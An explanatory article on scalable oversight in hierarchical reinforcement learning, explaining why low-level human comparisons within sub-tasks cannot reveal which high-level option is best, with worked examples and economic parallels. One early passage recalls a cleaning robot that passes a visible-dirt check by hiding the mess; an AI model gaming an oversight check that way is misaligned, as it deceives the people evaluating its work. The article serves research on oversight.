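# Identifying high-level options from low-level human feedback in hierarchical reinforcement learning

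## What does it mean to learn a high-level choice from feedback on its parts?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a machine-learning agent makes decisions on more than one level. On the upper level it chooses what to do next, such as which argument to add to an essay, and on the lower level it works out how to do it, word by word. Its trainers may have time to judge a paragraph but not the whole essay, so they give feedback on the parts. Whether this can also teach the agent which parts to choose depends on the kind of feedback. Yan and Lipton (2024) proved in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons between attempts at the same part are sometimes not enough, however many people supply.

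### Policies, returns and options

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, and its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A number called the reward measures how good the step was. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, and the best policy has the highest expected return over the whole task. Many researchers discount rewards so that later ones count for less. Yan and Lipton study tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps, and they don't discount rewards.

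An MDP of this kind contains only single steps, but people do not usually decide one step at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the example of a traveller who first decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, and only much later moves the muscles that lift a telephone to call a taxi. They added options to the MDP to give artificial agents these larger choices. An option has three components: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, an option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

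An agent with options also needs a high-level policy, which picks the next option whenever one ends. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that if the agent always lets an option run to its end, the options work like the actions of a shorter decision problem. The reward for an option in this problem is the expected sum of the rewards that the agent collects while the option runs. The agent may then need only a handful of choices to cover hundreds of steps, but a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour. Researchers often simplify the general definition of an option by letting every option run for a fixed number of steps or by tying each one to a goal that the agent should reach, and Yan and Lipton do both.

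A sub-policy is the lower-level policy that carries out an option. A sub-task (the technical papers call it a sub-MDP) is the short decision problem that the option creates, with its own starting state and last step. A plan is a sequence of options from the start of the job to its end.

### Why supervise work in pieces?

Interest in hierarchy as an aid to supervision goes back at least a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an agent on an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. A user could judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do this for every training example. Checking only for visible dirt is quick enough to do often, but a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess.

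Hierarchical reinforcement learning was one of the remedies they proposed. A top-level agent would take a small number of abstract actions and learn from rare outside rewards. It would delegate the details to sub-agents and reward them for completing what it had asked for. Yan and Lipton start instead at the low level, with a person who can judge short pieces of behaviour, and study how far those judgements can train the whole hierarchy.

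According to *Transect* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, agents on long tasks now produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and human reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) cites the complexity of an agent's work, as well as its volume, as a reason users may be unable to follow and evaluate it. Hierarchy helps somewhat by letting people review behavior at a more readable level. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the forces at a robot's joints are hard to interpret, whereas an observer can follow and correct a sequence such as reaching the stairs and then descending to the first floor.

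### A person who can judge only short stretches

Yan and Lipton model this situation mathematically. The job lasts H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It consists of H_h consecutive options of H_l steps each, so H = H_h × H_l. The person can give reliable feedback only on stretches no longer than max(H_h, H_l).

Suppose an essay has 10 arguments of 100 words each, every word is a step, and a person can read at most 100 steps. The person can read one full argument or a 10-item outline of the essay, but not the whole essay, which is 1,000 steps long. Feedback on the full argument is low-level because it concerns behaviour inside a sub-task. A comparison of two outlines is high-level feedback because it concerns plans, seen as sequences of options.

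Each option has a goal, which is the state in which its sub-task should end. A goal function *g* gives this state as *g(s, a)*, where *s* is the current state and *a* is the option. In the essay, *s* is the text so far, *a* might be the instruction to add a certain argument, and *g(s, a)* is the text with that argument in place. In Yan and Lipton's other example, a maze made of rooms, an option means going to one of the doors, and the goal is that door's location. They assume that each sub-task has at least one sub-policy that reaches the goal state with certainty.

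A sub-policy matters for the rewards it earns along the way as well as for reaching its goal. An eloquent, clearly structured argument and a clumsy one may both make the required point, but the first would earn more reward. The return of the whole task is the sum of the returns from its sub-tasks. The goals are still needed because each sub-task begins where the previous one stopped, so a sub-policy that earned high rewards but ended in a bad state would harm the sub-tasks that follow.

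This defines the best hierarchical policy in two stages. First, the best sub-policy for each sub-task is the one with the highest return among those certain to reach the goal. Second, the best high-level policy is the one that earns the highest return over the whole task when it uses those sub-policies. Regret is the difference between the return of this best hierarchical policy and that of the learned policy, and the aim of learning is to bring regret below some small number ε.

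The two levels depend on each other during training. An option may look poor early on only because the agent still executes it badly, and the reward the high-level policy receives for choosing it changes as the sub-policy improves. Any ranking of options therefore depends on an assumption about how well the agent will execute them. Under the definition above, the assumption is that it executes them as well as possible.

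The model makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the goal function is given in advance. Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the learned policy can only be as good as its goals, but they defend the assumption by noting that people already know how to divide up many long works, for example by outlining an essay before writing it. The second is that a person judges each short stretch correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) disputes this for research work. Most methods of scalable oversight split a hard task into sub-tasks and rely on one person to judge each correctly, but experts will probably still disagree about some of the sub-tasks. In that paper's view, splitting the task still helps as long as each sub-task is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Assuming correct judgements is useful for studying what feedback on parts can reveal, because human error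 then cannot explain any missing information.

### Ratings and comparisons

People can judge a short stretch of behaviour in two ways. They can rate it with a number, which researchers call cardinal feedback, or say which of two stretches is better, which is ordinal feedback. The number can be an amount of money. Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected 25,000 cardinal judgements of language-model responses by eliciting people's willingness to pay, a method from experimental economics.

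Comparisons became a standard tool partly because people find them easy to give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The contractors said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used the answers to train a model that predicts reward, and trained the agent on its predictions. The agent learned most of the tasks from 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, with feedback on less than one per cent of its interactions with its environment.

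To get from comparisons to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people answer. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues and Yan and Lipton both adopt. Write G(x) for the return of behaviour *x*. The probability that a person prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(x) − G(y))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in return. If the two returns are equal, the person picks each behaviour with probability one half. If the return of *x* is higher by 1, the person picks *x* about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their points.

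One comparison shows only an order, but with many comparisons of the same pair, the formula lets us calculate how much better *x* is from how often the person prefers it. This works only because people make mistakes. A person who never erred would choose the better behaviour every time, whether it was better by a little or by a lot. The calculation also relies on the strong assumption that people err exactly as the model describes. In practice, Christiano and colleagues modified the model to allow a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because human error does not vanish when the difference becomes extreme.

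The formula contains only the difference between two returns, not the level of either. Christiano and colleagues mention in passing that their comparisons left the overall level of the rewards undetermined, and give this as a reason for rescaling the predicted rewards to an average of zero. Their clips generally began from different states, so people compared behaviour across a variety of situations, but low-level comparisons in a hierarchy are between two behaviours from the same sub-task.

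### When is a kind of feedback sufficient?

Feedback can leave something about the reward undetermined, which may or may not matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise way to tell. It describes a source of data as a function *f*, where *f*(R) is everything that unlimited data of that kind would show if R were the true reward function. For comparisons, *f*(R) gives the probability that the person prefers one behaviour to another, for every pair of behaviours. The paper describes the purpose of the learning as a second function, *g*, where *g*(R) is the answer we want if R is the true reward, such as the best policy.

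A learning algorithm with unlimited data can at best find some reward function R′ that fits the data as well as the true reward R* does. The data source is guaranteed to suffice for the purpose if

*f*(R′) = *f*(R*) implies *g*(R′) = *g*(R*).

The answer is identifiable from the data if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same answer. Otherwise, there are two reward functions that give different answers but that no amount of such data can tell apart.

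The condition can be met without recovering the reward itself. Suppose two reward functions differ only in that the second adds a bonus when the agent enters certain states and deducts it when the agent leaves, with a suitable correction for discounting. Over a complete run, the bonuses and deductions cancel, apart from an amount that depends on the starting state. If this amount is the same for every starting state, comparisons of complete runs come out the same under both functions. Such comparisons therefore cannot identify the reward, but the same behaviour is best under both functions, so finding it does not require resolving the ambiguity.

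Skalse and colleagues also show that if people compare all possible fragments of behaviour with one another, and err as the Bradley-Terry model describes, unlimited data determine the reward of every step that can occur. This result relies on a very permissive range of comparisons, including those between a single step and an empty fragment in which nothing happens. They left the effect of restrictions, such as a minimum or maximum fragment length, to future work. The rule that both behaviours must come from the same sub-task is another such restriction, and it removes many of the comparisons their result needs.

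In the hierarchical setting, *f*(R) is the list of preference probabilities for all pairs of attempts at the same sub-task, and *g*(R) is the best option, or the best plan if there are several choices to make. The feedback is sufficient if no two reward functions that we consider possible give the same list but different best options. A single such pair shows that it is insufficient. Whether the feedback is sufficient therefore depends partly on what we assume about the reward before anyone gives feedback.

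### One report, two possible arguments

An agent might have to write a short report based on either argument A or argument B. These are its two options. With either option, it writes the draft in four steps, carefully or carelessly. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a draft's return is between 0 and 4. World 1 and World 2 are two possible reward functions for this task that differ only in which argument makes the better report.

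| Draft | Return in World 1 | Return in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 3 | 1 |
| A, careless | 2 | 0 |
| B, careful | 1 | 3 |
| B, careless | 0 | 2 |

There is a single high-level choice, so H_h is 1 and H_l is 4, and the person can read any of the four drafts in full. The person can compare the careful and careless drafts of A, or the careful and careless drafts of B, any number of times, but can't compare a draft of A with a draft of B. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and it has to decide from these comparisons whether to build the report on A or on B.

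## Why can comparisons within sub-tasks fail to show which sub-task to choose?

The agent can't decide between A and B from these comparisons. The careful draft of A has a return 1 higher than the careless draft in both worlds, so under the Bradley-Terry model the person prefers it with probability 0.731 in both. The same is true of the two drafts of B. The agent therefore learns to write carefully, but the probabilities of the person's answers are the same whichever argument makes the better report. If the agent picks the wrong argument, it gets a return of 1 even with a careful draft, when it could have gotten 3.

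In World 1, every draft of A earns 2 points just for being about A. These 2 points are an option offset, an amount of return shared by every behaviour within one option. The offset cancels when a person compares two drafts of A, but it counts in full when the agent chooses between A and B.

### The proposition

Yan and Lipton show in their Proposition 1 that this problem affects all deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same high-level policy from the same data. For any such algorithm that learns from N_l low-level comparisons, there is an MDP in which its regret is constant in N_l, so more comparisons do not reduce it. They explain that low-level comparisons rank the sub-policies for a single goal, but not necessarily sub-policies for different goals.

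The proposition holds as long as each algorithm that uses only low-level comparisons has high regret in at least one MDP. Such an algorithm may still do well in many environments, but it cannot guarantee low regret in all of them.

The proof uses a linear model of reward. Each step has a list of numbers, called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the features but not the weights. Adding up the features of all the steps gives the features φ(x) of a whole behaviour *x*, and its return is

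G(x) = θ · φ(x),

where θ is the list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The example needs only three features, [care, A, B]. The first is 1 for a careful draft and 0 for a careless one. The second is 1 for every draft of A, and the third is 1 for every draft of B. A careful draft of A has features [1, 1, 0], and a careless draft of B has [0, 0, 1]. The weights are [1, 2, 0] in World 1 and [1, 0, 2] in World 2, so the careful draft of A has a return of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 in World 1 and 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 in World 2, as in the table of returns. If the return is spread evenly over the draft's four steps, the reward per step is at most 0.75, within the permitted range of 0 to 1.

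### The proof

The proof in Yan and Lipton's appendix uses one starting state, a single choice between two options, and sub-tasks of two steps. Every behaviour *x* in the first sub-task has features [φ′(x), 1, 0], and every behaviour in the second has [φ′(x), 0, 1], where φ′(x) covers whatever distinguishes good execution from bad, like care in the example. The two possible reward vectors, [θ′, C′, 0] and [θ′, 0, C′], differ only in which option carries the positive bonus C′.

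Take two behaviours *x* and *y* from the first sub-task. If the first option carries the bonus, the difference in return is

G(x) − G(y) = (θ′ · φ′(x) + C′) − (θ′ · φ′(y) + C′) = θ′ · (φ′(x) − φ′(y)).

If the second option carries it, the difference is

G(x) − G(y) = (θ′ · φ′(x) + 0) − (θ′ · φ′(y) + 0) = θ′ · (φ′(x) − φ′(y)).

For two behaviours from the second sub-task, the two calculations swap and the result is the same. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference, so C′ does not affect the probability of any answer the person can give. The first two rows below show this for the example. The last row is a cross-option comparison, which the person cannot make here.

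| Comparison | Difference in World 1 | Difference in World 2 | Chance that the first draft wins, World 1 | Chance that the first draft wins, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful, A careless | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| B careful, B careless | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A careful, B careful | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Given any set of N_l answers, a deterministic algorithm has to choose one of the two options, and those answers were equally likely under either reward vector. Whichever option it chooses, it loses C′ when the other carries the bonus. This holds for any number of comparisons, so the loss is constant in N_l.

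Yan and Lipton set the shared weights θ′ to zero, so the person chooses at random in every comparison. The example gives care a weight of 1 to show that the failure can also occur when the person is not indifferent. The proof has two errors that do not affect the argument. Its formula for the person's answers subtracts φ′(τ) from itself, where the second term should refer to the other behaviour, and a stray ε₁ appears in one reward vector near the end.

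The agent can still fail to identify which option to choose even if it knows the features, how the environment responds to its actions, and the size of the bonus, as long as it does not know which option carries the bonus. Trying both options does not help, because all the agent's information about reward comes from the person and none from the environment.

The construction depends on a feature that is the same for every behaviour within an option but differs between options. If the quality that made A the better argument also varied between drafts of A, comparing those drafts could reveal how much that quality was worth.

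### Learners that use chance

Yan and Lipton's proposition covers only deterministic algorithms, but a short calculation extends it to learners that make random choices. Let *p* be the probability that the learner chooses A, given the randomness in the person's answers and any randomness of its own. The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so *p* is the same too. This holds even if the learner uses earlier answers to decide which pair to show next, because the next answer still has the same probabilities in either world.

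Suppose that the learner carries out whichever option it chooses as well as possible. Its expected regret is then

(1 − p) × C′ in World 1, where A is better, and

p × C′ in World 2, where B is better.

The two expected regrets add up to C′, so the larger is at least C′/2. Poorer execution could only increase them. Tossing a coin gives *p* = 1/2 and an expected regret of exactly C′/2 in each world, so no method has a better worst case. In the example, the coin toss loses 1 on average in both worlds, while an agent that always chooses A loses nothing in World 1 but loses 2 in World 2.

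Even a deterministic algorithm can make a random choice between the options, because it can base that choice on the person's answers, which are themselves random. In Yan and Lipton's construction, where every answer is a fair coin toss, it could choose the first option if the person preferred the first behaviour in the first comparison, and the second option otherwise. For any particular set of answers, this rule loses the full C′ in one of the two worlds, but averaged over the answers, it loses C′/2 in each. The bound on expected regret that holds for every algorithm, deterministic or not, is therefore C′/2, which is still constant in N_l.

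The guaranteed loss grows with the number of options. Suppose exactly one of *k* options has the bonus and the comparisons contain no information about which one. Then for at least one possible position of the bonus, the learner chooses the right option with probability at most 1/*k*. Its expected regret in that case is at least (1 − 1/*k*) × C′, which is 90 per cent of the bonus when there are ten options.

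### How large the loss can be

The loss is limited because each step earns at most 1, so a sub-task of H_l steps can earn at most H_l. The appendix nevertheless introduces the proof with the claim that the algorithm picks the "arbitrarily worse" high-level policy. In Yan and Lipton's two-step sub-tasks, C′ can be at most 2. In the four-step example, a careful draft already earns 1 for care, so the bonus can be at most 3.

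The phrase is more accurate if it refers to proportions. With the shared weights at zero, the wrong option earns nothing and the right one earns C′, so the agent loses everything it could have earned. The maximum loss also increases with the length of the sub-task, so the loss can be large when each option controls a long sub-task.

### Why better feedback of the same kind does not help

More comparisons improve the agent's estimate of how much care is worth. The standard error of that estimate (its typical error from chance) is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and about 0.023 after 10,000. But the comparisons do not change the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of World 1 against World 2 by the ratio of the answer's probabilities in the two worlds, and that ratio is always 1. If the agent began with good reason to think World 1 four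 times as likely as World 2, it would do well to choose A, but it would hold the same odds after a million comparisons.

Better sub-policies don't show the agent which sub-task to choose either. Suppose it has learned to write the best possible draft of each argument. The draft of A could be worth 3 and the draft of B worth 1, or the reverse. The agent still can't tell which, because it is uncertain about the rewards, and practice at writing doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

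Knowing how strongly the person prefers one draft to the other would not help distinguish the two worlds. The frequency of the person's answers already reveals the difference in return, which is 1 in both worlds. Even if the person reported that difference directly and without error, the report would be the same in both, because the offset cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the logistic formula and applies to any feedback on pairs from the same sub-task that depends only on the difference in return.

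Allowing for more complicated human error does not necessarily help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response from a language model has its own average reward and its own amount of noise. Adding the same constant to every average reward still leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The extra flexibility also means that comparisons alone no longer determine the scale of the rewards and the noise.

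Adding the same constant to the reward for every behaviour would not alter any ranking, but in a hierarchy each option can have its own constant, which comparisons within that option can't reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the corresponding result for language models that answer prompts: adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the probabilities of preferring one answer to another unchanged. This amount doesn't matter when a user supplies the prompt, because the model only has to choose among answers to it, but it does matter for an agent that chooses its own sub-tasks, because that agent is in effect choosing its own prompts.

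### What a trained reward model does about the missing offsets

In practice, an agent may still prefer one of A and B. Training a reward model on comparisons amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, which assigns a value to every weight, including those that the data cannot determine. The values of those undetermined weights depend on details of the training method.

A common method is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, such as a small multiple of the sum of their squares, to the prediction error that training minimises. In the example, the two drafts in every permitted comparison differ only in care, so the weights on A and B don't affect the prediction error. They affect only the penalty, which is smallest when both are zero. With plenty of data and a light penalty, the fitted weights are close to [1, 0, 0] in both worlds. The careful drafts of A and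 B then each have a predicted return of about 1, so the agent may take whichever option comes first in its list.

Even this tie depends on how the programmer encoded the features. Suppose the programmer records care as 1 or 0 for drafts of A, but as 0 or −1 for drafts of B. The difference between careful and careless is still 1 for both, so the model fits the person's answers just as well. The model can also still represent the true returns, if the weight on B is 1 higher than before. But the regularised learner again sets the weights on A and B to zero, so it no longer predicts a tie.

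| Draft | True return, World 1 | True return, World 2 | Predicted, original coding | Predicted, new coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, careless | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, careful | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B, careless | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Under the new coding, the agent prefers A by about 1 in both worlds, although A is worse by 2 in World 2. If the programmer had used the unusual coding for A instead, the agent would have preferred B, even though no person expressed either preference.

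Dropping the penalty does not remove the problem. Gradient descent, the usual way of training such models, changes each weight according to its effect on the prediction error. The weights on A and B do not affect that error, so they keep their initial values. If those values were random, they determine which argument the agent writes about.

Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts comparisons held out of the training data. If those comparisons are also within sub-tasks, changing the offsets does not affect how well the model predicts them. In the example, a model with the wrong offsets can reach 73.1 per cent accuracy, the highest any model could achieve given how often the person errs.

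Some recent methods give rewards a fixed reference point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an outside option, in effect the choice to reject every response on offer, and measures a response's reward by the odds that a person chooses it over rejection. This can show whether a response is good enough as well as whether it is better than another. But the method subtracts the value of the outside option separately for each prompt. In a hierarchy, the resulting rewards could be used to rank high-level options only if rejection had the same value in every sub-task, or if its value in each were known.

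### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied a similar structure since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden proposed the nested logit model of how people choose among alternatives that fall into groups, called nests. Train's chapter *GEV* (2012), from the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, is a standard reference. Woerman's lecture slides, *Week 9*, use the example of commuters in Boston. Driving alone and sharing a car form one nest, and taking a bus and taking a train form another.

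The model splits the value of an alternative *j* in group *k* into W_k, which every alternative in the group shares, and Y_j, which belongs to that alternative, plus a random term. If the groups are brands, for instance, W_k might include the quality of the brand. The probability of choosing *j*, given that the person chooses something in group *k*, is

P(j given k) = e^((W_k + Y_j)/λ_k) / Σ_i e^((W_k + Y_i)/λ_k) = e^(Y_j/λ_k) / Σ_i e^(Y_i/λ_k).

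The sum runs over all alternatives *i* in the group, and λ_k measures how independent their random terms are. The factor e^(W_k/λ_k) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. With two alternatives and λ_k equal to 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and W_k is the option offset.

The shared part, W_k, does affect which group people choose. The probability of choosing group *k* depends on W_k + λ_k × I_k, where I_k = ln Σ_i e^(Y_i/λ_k) summarises how good the alternatives within the group are. An economist can estimate I_k from choices within groups, much as an agent can learn from low-level comparisons how to carry out each option well. To estimate W_k, the economist also needs to see which groups people choose.

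*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to fitting these models with statistical software, uses data that Keith Head and Thierry Mayer analysed in 2004. The data cover 452 decisions by Japanese firms about where to build a new plant in Europe, with 57 regions in nine countries to choose from. The lower model covers the choice of a region within a country, and it can include wages and unemployment because they vary between regions. The upper model covers the choice of country. Corporate tax rates are recorded by country, so only the upper model can include them. The lower model also leaves out the firms that chose Ireland or Portugal, because each counts as a single region in the data and so offers no choice within it. This leaves 421 decisions.

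Economists can estimate the effect of corporate tax from these data because they know which country each firm chose. If they knew only how firms ranked regions within each country, they could not tell whether high taxes kept firms away.

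## How can an environment be built so that different options produce identical feedback?

In Yan and Lipton's proof, one of two options has a bonus, and the comparisons don't show which. The same failure can occur without an explicit bonus, for example when the options take different amounts of time or lead to different places.

Most of these cases follow one general method. It starts with a reward function, World 1, and a list of all the comparisons that the trainers will ask for. World 2 is World 1 plus a change to the reward that adds the same total to both sides of every comparison on the list, but different totals to different options. World 2 must also be a reward function that the agent can't rule out in advance, so if rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, they must still do so after the change.

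Suppose the best attempt at option A beats the best attempt at option B by *m* in World 1, and the change adds d_A to every attempt at A and d_B to every attempt at B. All differences in return within an option stay the same, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities match. The best option differs if d_B − d_A is greater than *m*. The cost of choosing the wrong option is then

L₁ = m in World 1, and

L₂ = d_B − d_A − m in World 2.

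As with the bonus, a learner can reduce its worst-case expected regret by choosing at random. If it chooses A with probability L₁ / (L₁ + L₂), its expected regret is L₁ × L₂ / (L₁ + L₂) in both worlds, and no learner can guarantee less.

If the person never makes mistakes, the change only has to meet a weaker condition. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) represents an errorless comparison as the set of all reward functions that give the winner at least as high a return as the loser. The size of the difference in return doesn't matter, so the change can alter it as long as the same behaviour wins each comparison and ties remain ties.

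### Options that take different amounts of time

Suppose an agent can answer a question in two sentences or in five, where each sentence is one step and the task ends with the answer. In World 1, each sentence of a careful answer earns 0.5 if the answer is short and 0.1 if it is long. In World 2, every sentence earns 0.5 more. A careless answer earns 0.2 less in total than a careful one of the same length.

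| Answer | Steps | Return in World 1 | Return in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, careful | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Short, careless | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Long, careful | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Long, careless | 5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

If the person compares short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, the careful version wins with probability 0.550 in every comparison in both worlds. But the short answer is better by 0.5 in World 1, and the long answer is better by 1 in World 2. A learner minimizes its worst-case expected regret by choosing the short answer a third of the time, which gives an expected regret of 1/3 in each world.

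This construction uses a result from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). Adding a constant *c* to every step raises the return of an *n*-step stretch by c × n, so the constant cancels in any comparison between stretches of the same length, even if they come from different options. The first two sentences of the careful long answer earn 0.8 less than the careful short answer in both worlds, so comparing them wouldn't distinguish the worlds either.

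Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points were added to each step's reward, so that every step earned 1 point, the agent would do best to avoid the goal forever. In the lecture slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox (2023) adds that comparing two stretches of behavior does not reveal this shift if they are equally long and neither includes steps after the task has ended. Those later steps earn zero by definition, so including them would provide a fixed reference point for the other rewards.

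The problem also arose when Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short stretches of a game in which a delivery agent crosses a grid and is penalised for every move. In the first 1,437 comparisons they kept, both stretches in each pair had the same number of moves before the job ended. When the researchers learned rewards from these answers, assuming that people judge by return, the resulting behaviour was always worse than moving at random. They then added pairs that ended at different times, so that they could infer from the answers whether an extra move was good or bad. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that adding artificial comparisons of a kind that reduces this ambiguity led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all its datasets.

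The example works only if all attempts at the same option are equally long, because comparing a four-sentence answer with a five-sentence one would give different results in the two worlds. Different options must also end the job at different times. This cannot happen in Yan and Lipton's model because the total number of steps is fixed at H, so adding a constant to every step raises the return of every plan by the same amount.

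### Goals whose value comes later

The next construction does fit their model. An agent in a maze starts in a room with a north door and a south door. It takes four steps to reach either door and four more to cross the room beyond, where the job ends. The table gives the returns for a careful and then a careless attempt at each sub-task.

| Sub-task | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the north door | 2 or 1 | 2 or 1 |
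| Walk to the south door | 2 or 1 | 2 or 1 |
| Cross the north room | 3 or 2 | 1 or 0 |
| Cross the south room | 1 or 0 | 3 or 2 |

Care is worth 1 in every sub-task, so the careful attempt wins each comparison with probability 0.731 in both worlds. Going north earns 5 in World 1 and 3 in World 2, while going south earns 3 in World 1 and 5 in World 2, so choosing the wrong door reduces the reward by 2. Comparing a walk to the north door with a walk to the south door would not help tell the worlds apart, because the two walks earn the same and the difference lies entirely in the rooms beyond the doors.

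Low-level comparisons therefore give no information about the value of the state in which an option ends, even if the person takes the future into account. Two walks to the north door end at the same place, so whatever the person thinks of the north room counts equally for both.

MAXQ, an older method for hierarchical agents, has a related weakness. It gives each sub-task its own value, which counts rewards only until that sub-task ends, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* accepts this limitation because it lets an agent solve each sub-task without regard to its context. As a result, the agent can take a poor route. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a room with two exits, where such an agent takes the nearer exit regardless of where it has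 to go next.

Yan and Lipton have the high-level policy name an exit in advance and give the sub-policy a bonus for reaching it. The bonus is at least 2 × H_h × H_l, which is twice the most that the whole task could otherwise earn. For an essay of ten arguments (H_h = 10) with 100 words each (H_l = 100), that is 2,000. The sub-policy then has no reason to take a different exit to collect more reward along the way. But the bonus is the same for every goal, so it doesn't help the high-level policy decide which exit to name.

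### A detour too long to see

Comparisons between options can also fail when the person never makes mistakes and sees only short clips. Knox and colleagues give a rule for building an environment where this happens for clips of any fixed length *n*. The agent can end the task immediately and receive a penalty *F*, or take a detour of *n* + 1 steps, each with a small penalty *k*. The detour is better if its total penalty, (*n* + 1) × *k*, is less than *F*.

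The detour is better in World 1, where *k* is less than F/(n + 1), and taking the penalty is better in World 2, where *k* is between F/(n + 1) and F/n. In both worlds, *n* steps of the detour add up to less than the penalty, and the person can never see the one further step that makes the detour worse in World 2. (The condition that Knox and colleagues print for the second reward function is wrong and would change some of the rankings. The condition given here preserves them.)

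| Clip length | Penalty | Steps in detour | Cost per step, World 1 | Cost of detour, World 1 | Cost per step, World 2 | Cost of detour, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

With one-step clips, the person always prefers a step of the detour to the penalty, because both 1 and 3 are less than 4. With two-step clips, there are four costs to rank, not counting clips in which the job is already over:

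- a single step that ends the job costs 1 in World 1 and 2.5 in World 2;
- two ordinary steps cost 2 and 5;
- paying the penalty at once costs 6 in both worlds;
- an ordinary step followed by the penalty costs 7 and 8.5.

The order is the same in both worlds, so the person's answers are too, even when the two clips come from different options.

In the one-step example, the wrong choice loses 2 units of reward in either world. For a given penalty, longer clips reduce the loss in World 2, because the total reward lost on a detour of n + 1 steps can exceed the penalty by less than F/n. With 100-step clips, that excess is less than 1 per cent of the penalty. But the detour can be longer than n + 1 steps. If it were ten times as long as a clip, the total reward lost could be almost ten times the penalty, and this still could not be detected from the rankings of clips.

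### Gambles judged by their outcomes

Knox and colleagues' other example for errorless comparisons uses a single step. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, because it then earns 0.5 on average, but the safe action is better if the prize is 9, because the risky one then loses 0.5 on average.

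The person compares outcomes and, in both worlds, ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. This ranking includes comparisons between the two options, since the safe outcome comes from one and the prize from the other. It shows that winning is better than playing safe, but not whether it is better by enough to justify the risk. The wrong choice lowers the average reward by only 0.5 here, but prizes of 30 and 1 would produce the same rankings, and the risky action would then average 10 in one world and −4.5 in the other.

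If people err as the Bradley-Terry model describes, unlimited comparisons do distinguish these worlds. In the one-step detour example, the person prefers an ordinary step to the penalty 95 per cent of the time in World 1 and 73 per cent of the time in World 2, so a modest number of answers would be enough. For the gamble, trainers would need tens of thousands of answers, because the person would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to a prize of 11 only about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100.

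This also depends on people making more mistakes when the options are close, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Someone who gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however close the options are, would produce the same answers in both worlds of either example. The examples therefore also apply to people who make mistakes at a constant rate.

### Offsets that do no harm

Many offsets that comparisons can't reveal don't change which plan is best. An offset is harmless if it adds the same total to every complete plan. The simplest kind depends only on the agent's task, such as a user's prompt, and *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves that this kind doesn't change the learned policy.

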